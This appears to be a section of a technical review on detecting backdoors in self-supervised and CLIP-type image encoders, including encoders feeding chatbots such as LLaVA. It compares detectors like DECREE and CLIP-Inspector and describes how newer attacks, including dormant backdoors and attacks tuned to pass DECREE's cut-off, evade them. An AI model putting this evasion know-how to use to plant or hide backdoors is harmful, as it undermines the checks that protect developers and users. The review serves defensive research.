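On average, the inverted triggers worked about six percentage points less often than the planted ones, and they didn't always resemble them. For the three patch attacks, the search put a patch in the correct corner. WaNet's trigger is a warp, which no mask and pattern can reproduce, but the search still found an irregular pattern that worked 90.8% of the time. A defender who only needs a working trigger may therefore not need UNICORN's learned transformation.

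The repair results suggest that the inverted trigger is connected to the backdoor and is not just an ordinary adversarial pattern that makes the model classify images as mushrooms. When Sun and colleagues retrained the BadCLIP model to ignore the inverted trigger, the attack success rate fell to 0.49%. It fell only to 33.42% when they instead used images individually perturbed to look like mushrooms to the model, and only to 54.33% when they used the universal perturbation.

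InverTune needs quite a lot of data for this. Sun and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet images. Their formula for the universal perturbation also includes each image's correct class, so the defender seems to need labels, or the model's predictions instead.

### One bounded perturbation per class name

Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) designed CLIP-Inspector mainly to detect backdoors in prompt-tuned CLIP models, and it needs only about 1,000 unlabelled images. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a task without changing either encoder. In the version they study, a small extra network uses each image's embedding to adjust the captions, and a dishonest training service can plant a backdoor in that network. DECREE would not help here because the image encoder is clean.

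For each candidate class $c$, CLIP-Inspector looks for one perturbation $\delta$ that makes every image come out as $c$. Let $l_c(x)$ be the similarity between image $x$ and the caption for class $c$. Over a set $D$ of images, the search minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c'\neq c} l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big], \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \frac{4}{255}.$$

The bracketed term is the target class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The bound limits the change in each colour value to about 1.6% of its range, so the perturbation is nearly invisible. Like UNICORN, the method fixes the perturbation's size and measures its effect. The images come from Open Images, a large public collection, and show none of the candidate classes. One pass through them, or 32 steps of gradient descent, is enough for each class.

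A backdoored class should have a high success rate and a low loss. CLIP-Inspector converts each measure to a number of standard deviations from the average over all the candidates, subtracts the loss score from the success score, and standardises the difference. It flags the model if any class scores 2 or more. On a model backdoored with BadCLIP (a different attack from the BadCLIP in the InverTune tests), the perturbation for the target class worked on 94.7% of images, while the best perturbation for any other class worked on about 28%.

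### CLIP-Inspector's results

Jindal and colleagues tested 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 (94%) correctly, catching 38 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagging one of the ten clean ones. That accuracy is less impressive given that 80% of the models were backdoored, but the area under the ROC curve was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, another inversion method. CLIP-Inspector seems to have identified the correct target in 37 of the 38 backdoored models it caught.

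The false positive rate of 10% comes from ten models, so its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 40%. All three errors occurred on datasets whose classes the model confuses: aircraft variants, textures and satellite images. The clean models for these datasets were only 32% to 50% accurate on classes left out of the tuning. The satellite dataset also has only ten classes, so the outlier test had few other classes to compare with the target.

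As with SSL-Cleanse, a cut-off of 2 looks too low for this many candidates. If the scores are again assumed to follow a normal distribution, about 68% of clean models with 50 candidates would have at least one score above it. Jindal and colleagues probably prevent these false alarms with a rule in an appendix, which discards a score if the perturbation works on fewer than half of the images. No class reached that level on the one clean model for which they give details. Some of their published scores are also higher than a standardised score can be. The highest is 13.3, but none of 50 values can lie more than about seven standard deviations above their average. They may have published the scores from before the second standardisation, and a defender would need to know which version the cut-off applies to.

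The ambiguity affects one of the paper's reported results, that CLIP-Inspector still caught eight of ten models trojaned by an attack designed to evade it. Applying the cut-off alone to the scores would give nine detections, and adding the extra rule would give seven.

A scan of 50 classes takes less than an hour on one A100 graphics card, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse and eight for Pixel Backdoor. Much of the difference is because the older methods made five passes through the images instead of one. The time grows with the number of class names, so scanning all 1,000 ImageNet classes could take up to 20 hours. Using fewer images would save time but weaken the search. On BadCLIP models, the perturbation for the target class worked 95% of the time with 1,000 images, 89% with 500 and 60% with 100.

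Jindal and colleagues also ran a small test closer to DECREE's task, in which they planted backdoors with three different blended triggers in CLIP's image encoder itself. CLIP-Inspector identified the target each time, with scores between 4.4 and 6.2. In November 2026, Jin and colleagues adapted CLIP-Inspector to five fully fine-tuned CLIP models with backdoors, and it flagged all five.

In the main tests, the list of candidates always included the attacker's target. A defender of a prompt-tuned model may well have such a list, because she chose the classes herself. For an encoder with no fixed task, she would have to guess the candidates, and she might find no trigger if she left out the target.

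### What class names cost and what they replace

Class names give the defender candidate targets and a comparison group, as labels would. Like SSL-Cleanse's clusters, they also let the search work without embedding collapse, because triggered images only have to be closer to one caption than to any other. However, the search may miss a target that is far from every name on the list. Feng and colleagues avoid this risk by searching without a target. Some newer work on CLIP-type models, such as *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also tries to avoid relying on prior knowledge of the target.

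Class names can't replace labels for encoders trained with SimCLR, MoCo v2 or BYOL, because these encoders have no text encoder to turn a name such as "mushroom" into an embedding that a search can target. A defender could instead target the average embedding of a few pictures of each class, much as UNICORN uses a reference picture. But she would then need labelled pictures for every class she wanted to check, or 10,000 pictures for 1,000 classes at ten each. Without them, she has to use clusters or DECREE's search.

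## Later tests of DECREE on larger encoders and newer attacks

DECREE and SSL-Cleanse can both scan an encoder without class names, but other researchers have re-tested DECREE much more often. In five papers from 2024 to 2026, DECREE missed the new attack each paper introduced, although it still caught BadEncoder on much larger encoders than before. Most of the new attacks succeed more than 90% of the time, so DECREE can't have missed them because they were weak, which was one explanation for the poisoning attacks it missed earlier.

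### CLIP and EVA encoders in chatbots

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE only on ResNets. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) ran it on two vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. One is a CLIP encoder for images of 336 by 336 pixels, used in LLaVA, a chatbot that can discuss pictures. The other is EVA, a very large encoder that learned by filling in hidden parts of images, used in a similar chatbot called MiniGPT-4. The developers of both chatbots left the encoders unchanged, so a backdoor in the encoder would carry over to the chatbot.

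The attacker wants the chatbot to describe a chosen picture, such as a cat lying on a carpet, whenever an image contains the trigger. The attack succeeds if the main subject of that picture appears in the chatbot's caption. Liu and Zhang compared BadEncoder, whose trigger is a white square, with a newer attack whose trigger is nearly invisible.

| Encoder | Backdoor | Attack success | PL1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
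| CLIP | none | – | 0.223 |
| | BadEncoder | 2% | below 0.1 |
| | newer attack | 100% | 0.220 |
| | newer attack, version without a target picture | – | 0.157 |
| EVA | none | – | close to 0.5 |
| | BadEncoder | 99% | below 0.1 |
| | newer attack | 99% | 0.498 |

The BadEncoder result on EVA is the best outside evidence in DECREE's favour. The backdoor works almost every time, and DECREE's reading is less than a fifth of the newer attack's reading, which Liu and Zhang describe as close to a clean encoder's. DECREE's basic idea therefore also works on an architecture that Feng and colleagues never tried.

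The CLIP result is less convincing, because BadEncoder hardly worked there and damaged the encoder. The backdoored encoder's embeddings of ordinary images had an average similarity of only 0.55 to the clean encoder's embeddings of the same images, compared with 0.95 for the newer attack. LLaVA performed badly with this encoder even when the images had no trigger. If the damage made ordinary embeddings more alike, a small pattern might have been enough to make them nearly identical, whether or not the backdoor worked. DECREE correctly flagged this encoder, but a developer would have noticed its poor performance anyway.

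With the newer attack on CLIP, the trojaned and clean readings differ by only about 1%. Two searches with different random starts could easily differ by more than that, so no cut-off would reliably separate the two encoders. A reading also needn't reflect how dangerous the backdoor is. On EVA, BadEncoder and the newer attack succeed equally often and move triggered images about equally close to the target picture, with average similarities of 0.72 and 0.76, but DECREE flags one trojaned encoder and passes the other by a wide margin.

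These clean readings are also higher than the 0.111 to 0.191 that Feng and colleagues give for their example clean ResNets. A fixed cut-off of 0.1 is therefore very lenient for EVA. DECREE would still classify a trojaned EVA encoder with a reading of 0.3 as clean, even though that is far below normal for its type. On CLIP, the version of the attack without a target picture gives a reading 30% below the clean one, so a cut-off of 0.2 would have caught it. But Liu and Zhang give single readings with no measure of spread, which isn't enough to set a separate cut-off for each type of encoder.

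Liu and Zhang also measured four other versions of their attack on CLIP and got readings of 0.181, 0.093, 0.072 and 0.051. DECREE would have flagged the last three. They chose one setting of the final version partly because it kept the reading above 0.1. The 0.220 reading therefore shows what an attacker can achieve by checking the attack against DECREE first, and an attacker who skips this check may well get caught.

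### Faint changes to the whole image

Three other papers report DECREE readings for attacks that change the whole image slightly. In two of them, *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls the encoder's training, as in BadEncoder.

*IPBA* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on federated learning, in which several organisations train one encoder together without sharing their images. Each trains a copy on its own images, and a central server averages the copies. One of the five participants in the experiment was malicious.

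All three papers use ResNet-18 encoders trained with SimCLR. The table shows the PL1-norm for each setting, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| Encoder trained on | Downstream task | Zhang and colleagues (2024) | Wang and colleagues (2025) | Wang and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.25 (99.7%) | 0.26 (96.1%) | 0.24 (96.8%) |
| | GTSRB | 0.15 (98.7%) | 0.37 (93.7%) | 0.36 (93.1%) |
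| | SVHN | 0.39 (98.8%) | 0.19 (92.8%) | 0.15 (94.9%) |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 (99.6%) | 0.23 (99.9%) | above 0.1 (99.7%) |
| | GTSRB | 0.20 (98.0%) | 0.31 (97.4%) | above 0.1 (96.4%) |
| | SVHN | 0.34 (99.8%) | 0.25 (99.5%) | above 0.1 (95.7%) |

DECREE judged the encoders clean in all 18 settings. The 15 exact readings average 0.26, slightly higher than the 0.23 that Feng and colleagues found for SSL-Backdoor and CTRL.

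In Feng and colleagues' stress test, the attack succeeded only 31% of the time when the average reading was about this high. Here the success rates are all above 90%, so a defender can't assume that a backdoor is unreliable just because DECREE misses it.

These attacks fall outside the scope Feng and colleagues set for DECREE because their triggers aren't patches. The misses are therefore less surprising, but they still matter to a defender who can't know what kind of trigger an attacker would use. Scanning a downstream classifier wouldn't have helped either. In the federated experiment, the Neural Cleanse index was between 0.98 and 1.37 in all six settings, well below the alarm level of 2, and *DSBA* also reports values below 2 throughout.

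The tables list readings only for trojaned encoders, so it is harder to say whether DECREE's readings for these encoders match those for clean ones. The closest comparison is Feng and colleagues' clean ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, which has a reading of 0.154. Two of the nine trojaned CIFAR-10 readings are about the same and the other seven are higher. If both sets of readings are comparable, raising the cut-off would flag clean encoders before it caught most of the trojaned ones.

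The readings may not be comparable, though, because a less thorough search returns a larger pattern for every encoder. Clean encoders scanned with the same code might also have readings of about 0.26, and DECREE might miss even a BadEncoder backdoor. Each group could have ruled this out by using its code to scan one encoder backdoored with BadEncoder. Only Liu and Zhang did this, so their result is easier to trust than the other three.

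All three papers show that their attacks work on encoders trained with MoCo and BYOL, but their DECREE results come from the default SimCLR set-up, so they still don't show how well DECREE works on encoders trained with other algorithms.

### Backdoors that stay dormant until fine-tuning

In the cases so far, the developer kept the encoder's weights unchanged and trained only a classifier on top. Many developers instead fine-tune the encoder, continuing to train all of it on images for their own task. Jin and colleagues study a backdoor that is dormant in the attacker's released encoder and becomes active only after fine-tuning, even though the developer's images are clean.

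The DECREE test used a ResNet-50, which was fine-tuned on RESISC, a set of aerial and satellite photographs in 45 classes. The attacker's target was "parking lot". The trigger produced that class on 0.01% of images before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards.

| Models | Number scanned | Flagged by DECREE | Flagged by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Backdoor dormant | 5 | 0 | 0 |
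| Backdoor activated | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Neural Cleanse's single detection was probably luck, since the attacker's target wasn't among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious.

A dormant backdoor is a problem for trigger inversion in general, because the search looks for a pattern that already has a strong effect on the encoder. If the trigger doesn't yet change how the encoder represents images, even a defender who stamped the exact trigger on her images would see nothing unusual. A perfect search would then return a pattern as large as the one it returns for a clean encoder. SSL-Cleanse would have the same difficulty, because it also relies on a trigger that works at the time of the scan.

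The test doesn't rule out a trace of the backdoor in these encoders. Jin and colleagues measured dormancy by how often the trigger produced the target class, but DECREE compares embeddings, and a trigger could make embeddings somewhat more alike without producing that class. The direct test suggested earlier for SSL-Backdoor, which uses the real trigger and needs no search, would show whether a signal remains in the encoder.

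Dormancy also can't be the full explanation, because DECREE missed the five activated models too, even though their backdoors worked on most images. As with SSL-Backdoor, either the triggered images share a class without having nearly identical embeddings, or the search failed. The pattern DECREE returned didn't resemble the real trigger, and its mask showed no clear location, which fits either explanation.

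Jin and colleagues used their own version of DECREE, with settings that make this result harder to interpret. The fixed weights would, if anything, make an encoder look more suspicious, so they are unlikely to have caused the misses. Stopping after 400 steps could make an encoder look less suspicious if the pattern was still shrinking. They report verdicts without PL1-norms, so readers can't distinguish a near miss at 0.11 from a reading of 0.5. They also didn't test an encoder with an ordinary patch backdoor, which would have shown whether this version of DECREE can flag a trojaned encoder at all.

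DECREE flagged none of the ten clean models, but with so few models, the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from 0% to 28%. The ResNet-50 also started from standard ImageNet weights, which were trained with labels. A clean encoder trained with SimCLR, MoCo v2 or BYOL might respond to small patterns quite differently, so this result is weak evidence about false alarms on self-supervised encoders. Jin and colleagues tried their attack on DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, but they ran DECREE only on the ResNet-50.

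CLIP-Inspector did much better in the same paper. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and used its reconstructed triggers to repair them, which cut the attack success rate to 2.15% and left accuracy at 95.07%. Its results aren't directly comparable with DECREE's, because the two detectors scanned different encoders and CLIP-Inspector had the class names. The results also list no clean CLIP models, so a detector that flagged every model would also have scored five out of five. In its own study, though, CLIP-Inspector wrongly flagged only one clean model in ten.

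A developer who fine-tunes an encoder has labels and class names for her task, so she can scan the finished model with methods that can't be used on the encoder alone. For dormant backdoors, this scan is probably more useful than scanning the encoder. The attacker also needs to predict the developer's task fairly well. In an experiment with a backdoor prepared for house-number photographs, the trigger changed 45% of predictions to the target digit after fine-tuning on house numbers, but only 0.04% after fine-tuning on handwritten digits.

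### Who ran the tests

The main tests in these five papers cover about 30 encoders or settings with newer backdoors, and DECREE flagged none of them. This is weaker evidence than 30 independent tests would be, partly because the 2025 federated study and *DSBA* share five authors and most of their settings. In every case, the people who designed the attack also ran DECREE. They knew the cut-off, could adjust the attack until the reading exceeded it, and had an interest in reporting that it did. An attack that DECREE catches also makes a less interesting paper, so such attacks may go unpublished.

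Feng and colleagues tested strong attacks with a white square as the trigger, which biased their results in DECREE's favor, the opposite of the bias in the later papers. So neither their detection rate of 99% nor the later papers' rate of zero shows how well DECREE would detect the backdoors that real attackers use.

The later tests give much more reason to doubt DECREE when it passes an encoder than when it flags one. They include no reported false alarms on clean encoders, although they covered very few, so a reading below 0.1 is still a good reason to reject an encoder. But a reading above 0.1 now rules out little more than a backdoor of the BadEncoder type, and an attacker who has read the DECREE paper has good reason to use another type.

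None of the five papers lists SSL-Cleanse among the defences tested, so it is unknown whether it would do better against these attacks. Liu and Zhang call DECREE the only effective current method for their setting and don't cite SSL-Cleanse, which is a notable omission because Zheng and colleagues designed it partly to find faint whole-image triggers. Scanning 30 small encoders with SSL-Cleanse would take only about ten hours, at about 20 minutes each, although EVA and CLIP would take longer.

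### Detectors that judge single images

Some label-free detectors look for triggers in individual images, whereas DECREE and SSL-Cleanse look for backdoors in encoders. *DeDe* (2024) trains a decoder to rebuild an image from its embedding and flags the image if the rebuilt version looks too different. Image-level detectors can work well on older attacks. On trojaned versions of Google's ImageNet encoder and CLIP, *TrojanDec* (2025) reports missing at most 1.16% of triggered images and wrongly flagging between 0.1% and 3.2% of clean ones. Newer attacks are a problem for these detectors too. In tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, an image-level detector called Beatrix caught 499 of 500 BadEncoder images but none of 500 with their own trigger. When Jin and colleagues tried DeDe on activated backdoors, it rejected 79% to 89% of clean images. Even a reliable image-level detector couldn't replace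 a check before release. To be protected, every developer who builds on the encoder would have to run the detector on every incoming image. It would also give no warning until somebody used the trigger, and by then the encoder might already be part of many products.
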